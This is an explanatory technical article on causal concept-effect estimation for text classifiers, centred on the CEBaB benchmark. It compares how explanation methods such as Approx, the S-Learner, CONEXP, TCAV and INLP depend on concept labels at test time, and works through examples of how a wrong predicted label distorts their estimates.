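# Concept labels at test time: ground-truth and predicted values in concept-based explanation

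## What is a concept effect, and where do concept labels enter?

In machine learning, concept-based explanation describes a classifier's behaviour in terms people already use, such as the quality of the food in a restaurant review or the presence of a car in a photograph, instead of single words or pixels. The causal *explanation methods* covered here estimate how much the output of a classifier, called the *explained model*, would change if one concept had a different value in the input while other relevant things stayed the same. Some of these methods need a person or a second classifier to state which concept values the input has before they can run. These statements are called *concept labels*, and they are sometimes wrong.

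*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) uses a one-line review as a toy example: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Suppose a classifier takes such a review and outputs a probability for each rating from one star to five. The question is what the classifier would output if the service had been good. In the example, the review has an overall rating of four stars, and a version with a friendly waiter has five. But those are human ratings, and the classifier may depend on the waiter's manners more than human raters do, or not at all. A faithful explanation describes the classifier's dependence even where it is unreasonable.

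With both versions of the review, we can calculate the effect of the change in service by subtracting the classifier's probabilities for the original from those for the friendly-waiter version. Suppose the probabilities for one to five stars are 0.02, 0.05, 0.18, 0.50 and 0.25 for the original, and 0.01, 0.01, 0.05, 0.23 and 0.70 for the friendly-waiter version (these figures are invented). The effect is then −0.01, −0.04, −0.13, −0.27 and +0.45.

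### Individual and average effects

Write f for the explained model, x for the review, C for the concept, c for its factual value (the value it has in the review as it stands) and c′ for the intervened value (the one it is imagined to take). Let u stand for the state of affairs behind the review, here the evening the diner had. Abraham and colleagues define the individual effect, or individual causal concept effect (ICaCE), as

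ICaCE(x, c → c′) = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u ] − f(x)

The "do" notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality. It means that someone intervenes to set the concept to c′, rather than selecting reviews in which the concept happens to be c′. The expectation E is needed because one evening could lead to many different texts. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) makes this explicit by separating the experience, U, from the circumstances of writing, V.

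The average effect is older. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, introduced it for image classifiers:

CaCE(C, c → c′) = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′) ] − E[ f(X) | do(C = c) ]

This formula describes the classifier over a whole population of inputs rather than for a particular input, which is useful for deciding whether to deploy it. Abraham and colleagues prefer the individual effect because they think the most practical question is why a model gave the output it did for an actual input.

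If restaurants with polite waiters also tend to have good kitchens, the difference between the classifier's average output on reviews that praise the service and on reviews that complain about it mixes the effect of service with that of food. Goyal and colleagues demonstrated a similar problem by training a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in a dataset where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. Flipping a bar's colour did not change the network's prediction, so the average effect of colour was zero. Yet TCAV, an explanation method that relies on correlations, gave colour an importance score of 1.0.

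Measuring a concept's effect therefore requires *control concepts*, the other concepts that must stay fixed while one changes. Which concepts to control depends on the question. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) would always hold confounders fixed, meaning concepts that influence both the concept under study and, by another route, the output. Mediators, the concepts through which the studied concept acts, may vary when measuring the total effect but must stay fixed when measuring only the direct effect. In a classifier that screens job applications, for instance, gender might act through education and work experience. Goyal and colleagues warn that the definition assumes one concept can change while the others stay fixed, which fails when two concepts exclude each other.

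An individual effect is hard to compute because one of the texts needed for the comparison doesn't exist. Anyone with access to the classifier can run it on any text, but the diner wrote only one review, not the one they would have written after the same dinner with a polite waiter. Wu and colleagues treat this as a version of what the statistician Paul Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference. Gat and colleagues point out that deriving the missing text exactly would require the complete process that generated the original, which no one has for real reviews. Explanation methods therefore use substitutes. They may find a different review that has the required concept values, have a language model rewrite the original, or estimate the classifier's output without producing a second text.

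### CEBaB and its reference effects

If the true effect cannot be observed, methods that claim to estimate it cannot be checked directly. Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB (the Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark) to provide an approximate check. They took 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable and paid crowdworkers to edit them. Each edit had a stated goal, such as making the opinion of the food negative, while keeping everything else constant. The resulting collection contains 15,089 texts, including the originals.

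The benchmark has four concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise), each with the value positive, negative or unknown. "Unknown" means that the review expresses no view on the concept, not that the label is missing. It is the most common value for noise, given to 5,883 of the 9,541 texts with a noise label. Five crowdworkers supplied each concept label, and five rated each full text from one to five stars. The majority label is the one that at least three of the five chose, and it matched the editing goal for 99% of the edits.

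An *edit pair* is two texts that descend from the same original and differ in the label of exactly one concept. The lobster review and its friendly-waiter version form such a pair, and so do two edits of one original if one praises the food and the other doesn't mention it. Subtracting the explained model's output on one member, x, from its output on the other, x′, gives a *reference effect*, f(x′) − f(x), which is used in place of the individual effect. The mean of these differences over many pairs estimates the average effect. For BERT, a pretrained language model that Abraham and colleagues fine-tuned to predict star ratings, changing food from negative to positive raised the predicted rating by an average of 1.90 stars, close to the 1.84-star rise in human ratings. For service, the predicted rating rose by 1.42 stars and the human rating by 0.98, so service affected this classifier's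 ratings more than it affected the human ones.

Abraham and colleagues kept all versions of a review in the same split of the data, so that no method is tested on another version of a review in its training set. If any version lacked a majority label, they put the whole group in the training data, so that every development and test text has a majority label. They made two training sets, an inclusive one with 11,728 texts and an exclusive one with 1,755. The exclusive set has only one text from each group, because a model trained on a review and its edits could learn the effects directly by comparing them.

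Wu and colleagues call human-edited texts approximate counterfactuals, and the approximation is sometimes loose. A random sample of edit pairs printed by Abraham and colleagues includes the pair "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The majority labels differ only in ambiance, negative in one and unknown in the other, but the edit reverses the writer's overall opinion and the human rating goes from one star to five. A single edit is also only one draw from the many texts over which the definition takes an expectation, and editors vary. In 176 cases the dataset has two edits of the same original towards the same goal, and most of these pairs differ by at most one star in their majority rating.

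Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) take the objection further in *LIBERTy*. They argue that a comparison with human edits measures how well a method imitates human editing, which favors methods that have a language model rewrite the review. Their benchmark starts from explicit equations for how concepts influence one another. The procedure draws a set of concept values and has GPT-4o write a text that expresses them, with randomness in its word choice switched off. It then changes one value, recalculates whatever depends on it, and has GPT-4o write the text again from the same template and invented author. Under this procedure, the second text is the exact counterfactual of the first, and the concept labels are set before the text is written instead of being read off it. However, all the texts are synthetic. Because dependent concepts change too, the reference is a total effect, whereas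 CEBaB's editors were told to leave the other concepts alone.

### Measuring a method's error

Given reference effects, the score of an explanation method M is its ICaCE-Error, the mean distance between what it estimates and what the pairs show:

ICaCE-Error(M) = (1/|D|) Σ Dist( f(x′) − f(x), M(x, c → c′) )

The sum runs over the pairs (x, x′) in the test data D, and lower is better. Abraham and colleagues use three distances. L2 is the Euclidean length of the difference between the two vectors, so it combines errors in direction and size. Cosine distance depends only on the vectors' directions, and norm difference is the absolute difference between their lengths.

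The invented effect above has length 0.54. An estimate with every entry halved would have a cosine distance of 0, which is a perfect score, but an L2 distance and a norm difference of 0.27. If every sign were flipped instead, the norm difference would be 0, the cosine distance 2 and the L2 distance 1.08. Label errors often cause *attenuation*, the shrinking of an estimated effect towards zero, and cosine distance cannot detect it when every entry shrinks by the same proportion.

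A method can estimate the average effect well and still have a high ICaCE-Error. Averaging the effects lets an overestimate for one review offset an underestimate for another, but ICaCE-Error averages distances, which are never negative and so cannot cancel. Abraham and colleagues define a separate error for average effects but do not evaluate any method with it.

### What "the concept labels" can mean

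For the question about good service in the lobster review, the factual value of service is negative and the intervened value is positive. The control concepts are food (positive), ambiance (positive) and noise (unknown). Researchers may call any of these values a concept label, but the values differ in status.

The intervened value is set by the question. If someone asks what the classifier would output had the service been good, they have set service to "positive", and nothing in the review can make that value wrong. The factual value and the values of the control concepts describe the text itself, so a person or a model has to label them, and those labels can be wrong. Even human annotators disagree. For the review "The food was average, but the service was terrible", three of CEBaB's five annotators labelled the food negative, one unknown and one positive.

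Abraham and colleagues list the label requirements of the methods they compare in a single column, where both c and c′ appear as labels needed at test time. The column correctly records what a user must enter, but it doesn't show that only c is open to error. In the benchmark itself, however, whether an edited review really expresses c′ has to be measured, which is why crowdworkers checked the edits. A mistake there distorts the reference effect used to judge the explanation method, but doesn't change the method's input.

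In the definition of the individual effect, the last term, f(x), needs no measured labels, because one can run the classifier on the review. The only difficulty is estimating the other term, the classifier's output for a text that does not exist. Methods differ in the labels they need because they estimate this output in different ways.

When a method needs labels matters as much as which labels it needs. Many methods learn from a collection of labelled texts before they explain anything. People can annotate that collection once, at a known cost, and check it without time pressure. CEBaB's exclusive training set is one such collection, as are the 500 texts that Toker and colleagues set aside in each of their three datasets for training explanation methods. The true concept values for those 500 texts are available if the experimenter wants them. *Test time* comes later, when a new input arrives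 and someone wants an explanation of it. Nobody has annotated a newly posted review, so a method that needs its concept values must get them from a *concept classifier*, a model separate from the explained one that predicts them from the text.

A method can need concept labels for training but not at test time. The causal proxy models of Wu and colleagues learn from pairs of texts matched by concept, but afterwards they need only the new review and a description of the change. A benchmark has human labels at test time too, because its edit pairs and reference effects depend on them. An experimenter working with CEBaB can therefore give a method the human labels of a test review or make it rely on predicted ones, while a user with a new, unlabeled review does not have this choice.

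## Which explanation methods need concept labels at test time, and why?

How much a user loses without human labels depends on the explanation method. Abraham and colleagues compared seven methods on CEBaB. Approximate counterfactuals (Approx), the S-Learner and conditional expectation (CONEXP) use only the explained model's outputs, and each needs at least one concept value from the new review. TCAV, ConceptSHAP, INLP and CausaLM use the explained model's internal representation of the review. They need no concept labels at test time, but they cannot answer some questions of the form "what if this concept had the value c′?"

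### Looking up another review

Approx is the simplest of the seven, and Abraham and colleagues included it as a baseline. It estimates the individual effect as

Approx(x, c → c′) = f(x_m) − f(x)

where x_m is a real review, usually by a different diner, with the concept labels that an edited version of x would have. To ask about good service in the lobster review, we replace the service label with "positive" and keep the other three labels. We then sample a review with this target profile, run the explained model on both reviews and subtract.

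The search needs labels for food, ambiance and noise to define the target profile. In CEBaB, a concept classifier predicts them. Abraham and colleagues list all the concept values as required, but the search does not use the factual value of the changed concept, because the intervened value overwrites it. Mislabeling the lobster review's service as unknown therefore leaves the target profile the same, while an error in a control concept, such as food, changes it.

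Abraham and colleagues do not count Approx among the methods that control for confounding. This seems a little harsh, because matching on every label holds the labelled concepts fixed. Only the unlabelled properties vary freely, such as the length of the review, the kind of restaurant and how strongly the diner felt.

Exact matching becomes harder as the number of concepts grows. Four concepts with three values each give 81 possible profiles. In the workplace-violence dataset of Toker and colleagues, the seven concepts that describe a nurse can combine in 3,456 ways, but there are only 500 candidate texts. Their version of Approx therefore accepts one mismatched concept when no perfect match exists, and it retrieves three matches instead of one. They also test ConVecs, a softer variant that joins the concept classifier's probabilities for all concepts into one vector and finds the candidates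 with the most similar vectors. ConVecs avoids forcing an uncertain prediction into a single label, but it still depends on a concept classifier for information about the control concepts.

### Predicting the output from the labels

The S-Learner replaces the search with a regression. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, gave this name to a general procedure for estimating how a treatment's effect varies between people. The procedure fits a single model (hence the "S") that predicts the outcome from a person's characteristics and whether they received the treatment. It then predicts the same person's outcome with and without the treatment, and subtracts the second prediction from the first. Epidemiologists call this procedure g-computation (*Meta-Learners for Estimation of Causal Effects*, 2022).

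In the CEBaB version, the changed concept is the treatment, the control concepts are the characteristics and the explained model's output is the outcome. Abraham and colleagues fit a logistic regression, r, that predicts f(x) from the concept labels alone. Writing k for the values of the control concepts, the estimate is

S-Learner(x, c → c′) = r(c′, k) − r(c, k)

The S-Learner's estimate depends on the review's wording only through its labels, so two reviews with the same four labels get the same estimate. Unlike Approx's estimate, it also depends on the factual value, c, because the S-Learner subtracts the regression's prediction of the explained model's output, r(c, k), rather than the actual output, f(x).

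The control concepts have the same values in both terms, but they still affect the estimate because the regression is logistic. In a linear regression without interaction terms, they would cancel, and the estimate would be the same for every review. Suppose the explained model outputs the probability that a review is favourable, and in the regression, changing service from bad to good adds 2 to the log-odds (the figures are invented). For a review with mixed opinions on everything else, the log-odds might be −1 with bad service and 1 with good, so the probability rises from 0.27 to 0.73. For a review that praises everything else, they might be 3 and 5, so the probability rises only from 0.95 to 0.99. The effect is 0.46 in the first review and 0.04 in the second, and this difference is due entirely to the control labels.

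Künzel and colleagues state two conditions for estimating effects this way. First, there must be no hidden confounders, so the labelled concepts must include everything that is both correlated with the changed concept and influences the output. Second, treated and untreated cases must both be possible for every combination of characteristics. When the second condition fails, the violation is visible with Approx because the search finds no matching review, but the S-Learner still returns a number by extrapolating from reviews with other combinations.

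The S-learner has a further weakness because it uses a single model. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) notes that it treats the treatment as an ordinary input, which the fitted model can leave out. The estimated effect of a concept with little influence on the output could then be close to zero even though the real effect is not. The T-learner avoids this by fitting a separate model for each treatment group, but it would need the same labels for the control concepts because each model takes them as inputs.

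### Comparing group averages

CONEXP drops the control concepts altogether. Goyal and colleagues introduced it as a non-causal baseline, with the same formula as the average effect but without the "do":

CONEXP(c → c′) = E[ f(X) | C = c′ ] − E[ f(X) | C = c ]

CONEXP averages the explained model's output over the reviews that praise the service and subtracts the average over those that complain about it. For a new review, it needs only c and c′, which determine which two averages to subtract. If the person asking specifies both, as in "from negative to positive", no classifier has to predict them. But the answer then applies to the review only if its service label is negative.

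CONEXP needs few labels because it does not hold the other concepts fixed. Suppose that good service adds one star to the classifier's predicted rating and good food adds two, and that 80% of the reviews that praise the service also praise the food, compared with 30% of those that criticise the service. The difference in average predicted rating between these two groups of reviews is then 1 + 2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 2 stars, twice the true effect of service.

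Goyal and colleagues measured this error in experiments with coloured bars. In one dataset, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical bars were red. The network ignored colour, so colour's true effect was 0.00, but CONEXP estimated it at 0.21. If the two classes are the same size, the colour imbalance alone would produce a difference of 0.20 for a classifier that recognises orientation perfectly, so confounding accounts for nearly all of the estimate.

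### Measuring sensitivity inside the model

A neural text classifier usually works in two stages. An encoder, φ, turns the review into a vector, and a classification head, h, turns the vector into probabilities, so that f(x) = h(φ(x)). Whatever the model has picked up from the review about food or service is already in φ(x), so a method that can read or change this vector does not need to be given the concept values separately.

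TCAV stands for "testing with concept activation vectors". To build a concept vector, one collects texts that contain the concept and texts that do not, runs them through the encoder and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of vectors. The concept vector, v_C, is perpendicular to the boundary between the groups. For a new input, the method calculates how quickly the score of each class k rises as the representation moves along v_C:

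TCAV_k(x) = ∇h_k(φ(x)) · v_C

The method needs concept labels for the example texts but not for the input x. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced the method, states that the concepts don't need to be known when training the model to be explained, so the examples can be collected afterward.

The original TCAV score describes a whole dataset: it is the share of inputs for which this slope is positive. Abraham and colleagues needed an estimate for each review, so they kept the slope and passed it through the tanh function, which limits it to values between −1 and 1. But a slope measures the response to a tiny movement, whereas the individual effect concerns a complete change of value. The concept vector is also only as specific as its examples, so with the coloured bars it can capture orientation as well as colour. Even the mild imbalance of the 60/40 dataset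 led TCAV to give colour a score of 0.76.

A bigger problem on CEBaB is that the formula contains neither c nor c′. Abraham and colleagues trained each concept vector to separate reviews that mention the concept, whether favourably or not, from reviews that leave it unknown. The estimate for a given review is therefore the same for every change in the concept. But the reference effect of changing a concept from negative to positive is the exact opposite of the effect of changing it back. If a method gives the same vector for both changes, its cosine distances from the two reference effects are 1 − a and 1 + a for some a, so they always average 1. TCAV's mean cosine distance on CEBaB is about 1 for every model tested, the same as for random guesses, though Abraham and colleagues leave the reason open. A concept vector trained on negative and positive reviews, with its sign reversed for the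 opposite change, might avoid this problem without a label for the new review.

ConceptSHAP takes a different approach to the same representation. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, which divides the proceeds of a joint effort among players according to what each adds. Here the players are the m concepts, and the value for a concept C is

ConceptSHAP(C; x) = Σ_S [ (m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m! ] · [ η(S ∪ {C}) − η(S) ]

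The sum runs over all sets S of the other concepts. To calculate η(S), the method keeps only the part of φ(x) that lies along the concept vectors in S, uses a small trained network to map it back to a full representation, and applies the classification head. With four concepts, there are eight such sets. The empty set and the set of all three other concepts each have weight 1/4, and the other six each have weight 1/12. The result is a weighted average of how much the output changes when information about C is added.

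This calculation needs only the vector φ(x) and the concept vectors. Like TCAV, it doesn't use c or c′, so it measures what the information about food contributes, not what would happen if the food were better. Toker and colleagues regard both TCAV and ConceptSHAP as primarily global methods and do not use them to explain individual inputs. The original ConceptSHAP learns its concept vectors automatically. Abraham and colleagues replaced these with vectors trained on labelled reviews to compare methods fairly on the same four concepts. The need for training labels therefore comes from their adaptation.

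### Removing a concept from the representation

INLP and CausaLM construct a version of the review's representation from which the information about a concept is missing. Both then estimate the effect as

h′(φ_−C(x)) − h(φ(x))

where φ_−C(x) is the representation without the concept and h′ is a classification head trained on representations of this kind.

INLP, or iterative nullspace projection, was originally a way of removing bias from word embeddings. One trains a linear classifier to predict the concept from the representation, which gives a direction w of length 1, and then subtracts the part of every representation z that lies along it:

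z → z − (w · z) w

That classifier can no longer distinguish the concept's values, but another might still do so using other directions, so one trains a new classifier and repeats the step. Abraham and colleagues did this ten times and found that the classifiers' accuracy fell to chance after four or five. The finished projection is the same for every review. It removes whatever the review says about the food, good or bad, so it doesn't need a food label at test time.

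The projection also removes some information about any control concept whose direction overlaps with that of the removed concept. If the directions for food and service have a cosine of 0.5, for example, removing food would shrink a difference between two reviews along the service direction by 13%. INLP needs no labels for the control concepts because, like CONEXP, it does not control for them.

CausaLM controls for confounding during training. It trains a second version of the language model with an adversarial task, in which one component learns to predict the concept from the representation while the rest of the model learns to prevent this. Another task preserves information about a control concept. For this control, Abraham and colleagues chose only the potential confounder most correlated with the concept under study. The second model learns what to keep from the training labels for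 this confounder, and at test time it processes the review without any labels. The method requires a separate training run for each concept and access to the explained model's training procedure.

Both methods remove information without replacing it, so they can estimate a change well only when c′ is "unknown". This excludes a large part of the changes users might ask about. In 3,841 of CEBaB's 9,768 edit pairs (39%), one text is positive about the concept and the other is negative. For the noise concept, the share is 71%. The lobster question also involves a change between positive and negative.

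The average effect of changing a concept from negative to positive can be approximated by combining the effects of two removals. In the reference effects for BERT, removing a negative opinion of the food raises the predicted rating by an average of 1.00 stars, and removing a positive one lowers it by 0.82. These add up to 1.82 stars, close to the 1.90 for changing directly from negative to positive. But calculating the two averages still requires the factual labels, to identify which reviews are negative and which are positive. The approximation does not work for a single negative review, because the second removal would have to start from a positive version of the text, which does not exist.

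For some concepts, such as gender, removal has no clear meaning, because the change is from one value to another and neither means absence. Toker and colleagues tested LEACE, a more recent method that erases a concept from the representation in one step, only on their disease-detection data, where erasing a symptom can mean that the patient does not have it. They also limited it to the three explained models whose internal representations they could modify. This excluded GPT-4o, which outsiders can use only through its maker's interface.

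### The requirements compared

The table gives the requirements of the versions tested on CEBaB. "Outputs" means that one only has to run the explained model on texts.

| Method | Factual value (c) | Intervened value (c′) | Control concepts | Training labels | Model access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | Not used in the search | Set by the user | All | All concepts, for the candidate reviews | Outputs |
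| S-Learner | Needed | Set by the user | All | All concepts | Outputs |
| CONEXP | Needed | Set by the user | None | The changed concept | Outputs |
| TCAV | Not needed | Not used | None | The changed concept | Weights |
| ConceptSHAP | Not needed | Not used | None | All concepts | Weights |
| INLP | Not needed | Always "unknown" | None | The changed concept | Weights |
| CausaLM | Not needed | Always "unknown" | None | The changed concept and one control concept | Training procedure |

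Approx and the S-Learner also need labels to train the concept classifier that supplies their test-time labels. As tested, all seven methods need some labelled texts.

A method that treats the explained model as a black box and changes one concept while holding the others fixed needs to know the values of those other concepts. Suppose two reviews complain about the service, one after an excellent meal and the other after a terrible one, and a polite waiter would change the classifier's output much more for the first. A method without information about the food cannot tell the two reviews apart, so it gives the same estimate for both.

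The information can also come from embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's content. Three of the matching methods that Toker and colleagues tested select candidate texts that have the intervened value, then pick those whose embeddings are most similar to the input's. The candidates need labels for the changed concept, but the input needs none for its control concepts. The user has to assume, however, that texts with similar embeddings also have the same values for the control concepts, which the procedure doesn't guarantee.

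Goyal and colleagues have a comparable method for images. Their encoder network takes an image, its class label and the factual value of the concept, and infers a code for the rest of the picture. A second network then generates a new image from the same code with the concept's value reversed. The method still requires a label for the changed concept, but the information about everything else comes from the image. Rewriting a review with a language model works on the same principle, as do causal proxy models, which take the control concepts directly from the text.

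## How does a classifier supply the labels, and what does one wrong label do?

For Approx and the S-Learner, Abraham and colleagues predicted the control concepts with a classifier, even though CEBaB comes with human labels. Of the 15,089 texts, 1,024 have no human label for food and 5,548 (37%) have none for noise. The sample record published with the dataset is a complaint about a restaurant that overbooked and ignored a reservation. Five people labelled its service and five labelled its noise, but the food and ambiance fields are empty.

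### The concept classifiers

To predict concept labels, Abraham and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained language models (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2) and trained an LSTM, an older kind of neural network. The input is the review, a separator and the name of one concept. To label the service in the lobster review, the concept name would be "service", and the model would output a probability for each of the values positive, negative and unknown. The *hard label* is the value with the highest probability. Because the input includes the concept's name, a single model can label all four concepts, one per run.

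The table gives the classifiers' macro-F1 scores on CEBaB's test texts, averaged over five training runs.

| Concept classifier | Exclusive training set (1,755 texts) | Inclusive training set (11,728 texts) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| RoBERTa | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| LSTM | 0.82 | 0.87 |

Training on nearly seven times as much data raised the three pretrained models' scores by only 0.02. Predicting concepts is also easier than predicting star ratings, on which the same four types of model scored between 0.60 and 0.70 after training on the exclusive set.

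Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the three label values (positive, negative and unknown), however common each is. F1 for a value is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of texts given that label that have the value, and recall is the share of texts with the value that are given that label. A classifier that labelled every text "unknown" for noise would get 62% of CEBaB's noise labels right, but its macro-F1 would be only about a quarter, because F1 would be zero for positive and negative.

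When a classifier does about equally well on every value, macro-F1 and accuracy are close. For example, *gpt2.CEBaB_confounding.uniform.absa.5-class.seed_43*, a related concept classifier on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, has an accuracy of 0.865 and a macro-F1 of 0.861. Abraham and colleagues do not report accuracy for the pretrained models in the table, but about 87% is a reasonable guess.

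The 87% accuracy is for single labels, and each review has four. If errors are independent, all four labels are right for 0.87⁴ = 57% of reviews. Real errors probably cluster, since a sarcastic or vague review is hard to label on several concepts, and this leaves more reviews with no errors. Without assuming independence, the share could range from 48%, if no review has more than one wrong label, to 87%, if the errors for all four concepts fall on the same reviews. If an explanation method needs only the three control labels, all three are right for 66% of reviews, assuming independence.

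The scores may also overstate performance on reviews from outside the benchmark. Every test text has a majority label, so the test excludes the cases on which annotators were most divided. Most of CEBaB's texts are also edits in which crowdworkers tried to make one opinion clear or remove it.

Abraham and colleagues do not state which training set they used for the classifier that supplies labels to Approx and the S-Learner. Hugging Face hosts public classifiers trained on the exclusive and inclusive sets, such as *bert-base-uncased.CEBaB.absa.exclusive.seed_88* and *bert-base-uncased.CEBaB.absa.inclusive.seed_66* (2022). For BERT, the choice makes little difference. If we treat macro-F1 as accuracy, an increase from 0.87 to 0.89 raises the share of reviews with four correct labels from 57% to 63%.

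### Two versions of the S-Learner

In the S-Learner's formula, where r is the regression, the labels of the control concepts, k, come from the concept classifier. The published descriptions differ on where the factual value of the changed concept comes from. With a hat marking predicted labels, the two versions are

CEBaB: r(c′, k̂) − r(c, k̂)

Wu and colleagues: r(c′, k̂) − r(ĉ, k̂)

In CEBaB's formula, c and c′ are both inputs to the method. Abraham and colleagues also write that the S-Learner has access to the direction of the intervention (from which value to which) in addition to the predicted labels. This matches ordinary practice with S-learners. For example, the prediction code in CausalML, a library for estimating treatment effects, sets the treatment column itself. However, Abraham and colleagues also write that the concept labels are predicted from the text, without exempting the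 changed concept, so their description is not entirely clear.

Wu and colleagues state that they predict all the concepts with one of the BERT concept classifiers released with CEBaB. For the changed review, they replace the predicted value of one concept with c′, and for the original review, they keep the predictions as they are. This suits a user who asks "What if the food had been good?" without stating what the review says about the food now. Someone or something then has to supply the current value, c, and if a classifier does, CEBaB's formula becomes the same as Wu and colleagues' formula.

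Abraham and colleagues describe a regression trained on labelled concepts, while Wu and colleagues train theirs on the classifier's predictions. An argument for using predictions is that the regression then gets the same kind of input in training as at test time. But a classifier usually makes fewer mistakes on texts from its own training set, so if both models learn from the same reviews, the regression is fitted to cleaner labels than it will get later. Mistakes that remain in the training labels change the regression's coefficients, which affects the estimates for all later reviews, including those the classifier labels correctly.

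It is unclear which version produced the published results. Both papers report S-Learner scores for four explained models and three distance measures. When Wu and colleagues train without counterfactual texts, all twelve of their scores and standard deviations match those in CEBaB to two decimals, even though Abraham and colleagues averaged over five training runs and Wu and colleagues over three. Two separate experiments would be unlikely to agree this closely. The groups share several authors, so they may well have reused the same results or code, in which case at least one of the descriptions is inexact, though we can't tell which from the scores.

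### One wrong label in the S-Learner

A small example shows why the difference matters. Let food and service each be either good (1) or bad (0), and let the explained model output the probability of a positive rating. To isolate the effect of label errors, assume that this probability depends on nothing else and that the regression reproduces it exactly:

log-odds of a positive rating = −2 + 3·food + 1.5·service

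The review we want to explain complains about the food and praises the service, so food is 0 and service is 1. If the food had been good, the model's log-odds would rise from −0.5 to 2.5 and its probability from 0.378 to 0.924, so the correct effect is a 0.55 increase in probability.

Suppose the concept classifier labels the service as bad. The regression calculates both predictions with service at 0, so the log-odds rise from −2 to 1 and the probability from 0.119 to 0.731. The estimate is 0.61, which is 0.07 too high.

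This error is small given how wrong the classifier's label for the service is. The wrong label lowers the prediction for the unchanged review by 0.26 and the prediction for the changed review by 0.19, and these reductions mostly cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the other. The remaining error comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which is steepest where the log-odds are 0 and the probability is 0.5. A rise of 3 in the log-odds therefore changes the probability most when its midpoint is 0. The rise from −2 to 1 has its midpoint at −0.5, which is closer to 0 than the correct rise's midpoint of 1.

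A wrong control label can therefore make an estimate too large or too small, depending on where it puts the review on the curve. For improving bad service in a review with bad food, the correct effect would be 0.26, and mislabelling the food as good would reduce the estimate to 0.19. The estimate is furthest off when the wrong label moves a review between the steep and flat parts of the curve.

A mistake about the changed concept has a different result. Suppose the classifier gets the service right but mislabels the food as good. In Wu and colleagues' version, the regression uses food = 1 for the original review, because of the classifier's mistake, and for the changed review, because 1 is the intervened value. The two predictions are identical, so the estimated effect is exactly 0. If the user supplies c = 0, as CEBaB's formula allows, the estimate stays at 0.55 despite the classifier's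 mistake.

When a benchmark scores an estimate of zero, the L2 distance and the norm difference both equal the length of the reference effect. Cosine distance is undefined because a zero vector has no direction, so the experimenter must decide what value to enter.

With CEBaB's three values, a wrong factual label doesn't always make the estimated effect zero. In Abraham and colleagues' reference effects for BERT, removing a complaint about the service raises the predicted rating by an average of 0.89 stars, and removing praise lowers it by 0.45. Suppose a review complains about the service, and we want to know what BERT would output if the review didn't mention the service. If the classifier mistakes the complaint for praise, the S-Learner with a predicted factual value estimates the effect of removing praise. A regression that reproduced these averages would give −0.45 stars instead of +0.89,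 which has the wrong sign.

Errors in the factual value are easy to catch. Someone who asks what would happen if the food had been good presumably doesn't think the review already praises it, so when the predicted value equals the intervened one, a program can ask the user for the factual value instead of returning zero. An error in a control concept can't be caught this way, because an estimate of 0.61 looks as plausible as one of 0.55.

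### The same errors in Approx

In Approx, the explained model's output on the review itself doesn't depend on any label, so that part of the calculation is exact even when the concept classifier is wrong. A wrong label can cause an error only by affecting which match is chosen.

In the example, the right match praises both the food and the service, and the explained model outputs 0.924 for it. Subtracting 0.378 gives the correct effect of 0.55. If the classifier labels the service as bad, the search looks for a review with good food and bad service instead. The model outputs 0.731 for that review, so the estimate falls to 0.35. Mislabelling the food does not change the estimate, because the search does not use that label.

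| Error of the concept classifier | S-Learner, factual value given | S-Learner, factual value predicted | Approx |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Service labelled bad | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Food labelled good | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The same wrong service label adds about three times as much error to Approx as to the S-Learner (0.19 against 0.07), even though Approx has an exact component. The wrong label shifts both of the S-Learner's predictions in the same direction, so the shifts partly cancel, but it shifts only one of Approx's two outputs. With a mislabelled control concept, Approx in effect estimates what would happen if the food became good and the service became bad at the same time.

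The resulting error is roughly the effect of the mislabelled concept, which can be larger than the effect being estimated. For BERT, changing the noise from negative to positive raises the predicted rating by an average of 0.75 stars, and changing the food from positive to negative lowers it by 1.90. Suppose someone asks how a better noise level would change the predicted rating of a review that praises the food, but the classifier labels the food as negative. Approx then compares the review with one that praises the noise level and complains about the food. If the two effects add up, the estimate is 0.75 − 1.90 = −1.15 stars, so less noise appears to lower the rating. A linear S-Learner without interaction terms would avoid this error.

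Abraham and colleagues write that they sample matches using predicted labels. If these include the labels of the candidate reviews, the search can go wrong even when all the labels of the input are right. For example, if the classifier misses a candidate's complaint about the service, that candidate can pass as a match for a review that doesn't mention the service. Human labels for the candidates would mostly prevent this, and one can pay for them just once because the set of candidates is fixed.

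Using the exact output on the original review also has a drawback, because that output depends on everything the explained model responds to in the text, including the diner's choice of words, and the match was written by a different diner. If warm phrasing had raised the model's output on our review from 0.378 to 0.45, and the match lacked that warmth, Approx would underestimate the effect by 0.07 even with perfect labels. The S-Learner ignores the wording, so it would still return 0.55.

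### Probabilities instead of hard labels

A hard label discards the classifier's uncertainty, so the estimate is the same whether the probability of good service was 0.51 or 0.99. Neither Abraham and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues specify whether the S-Learner's regression receives hard labels or probabilities, and the formulas allow both.

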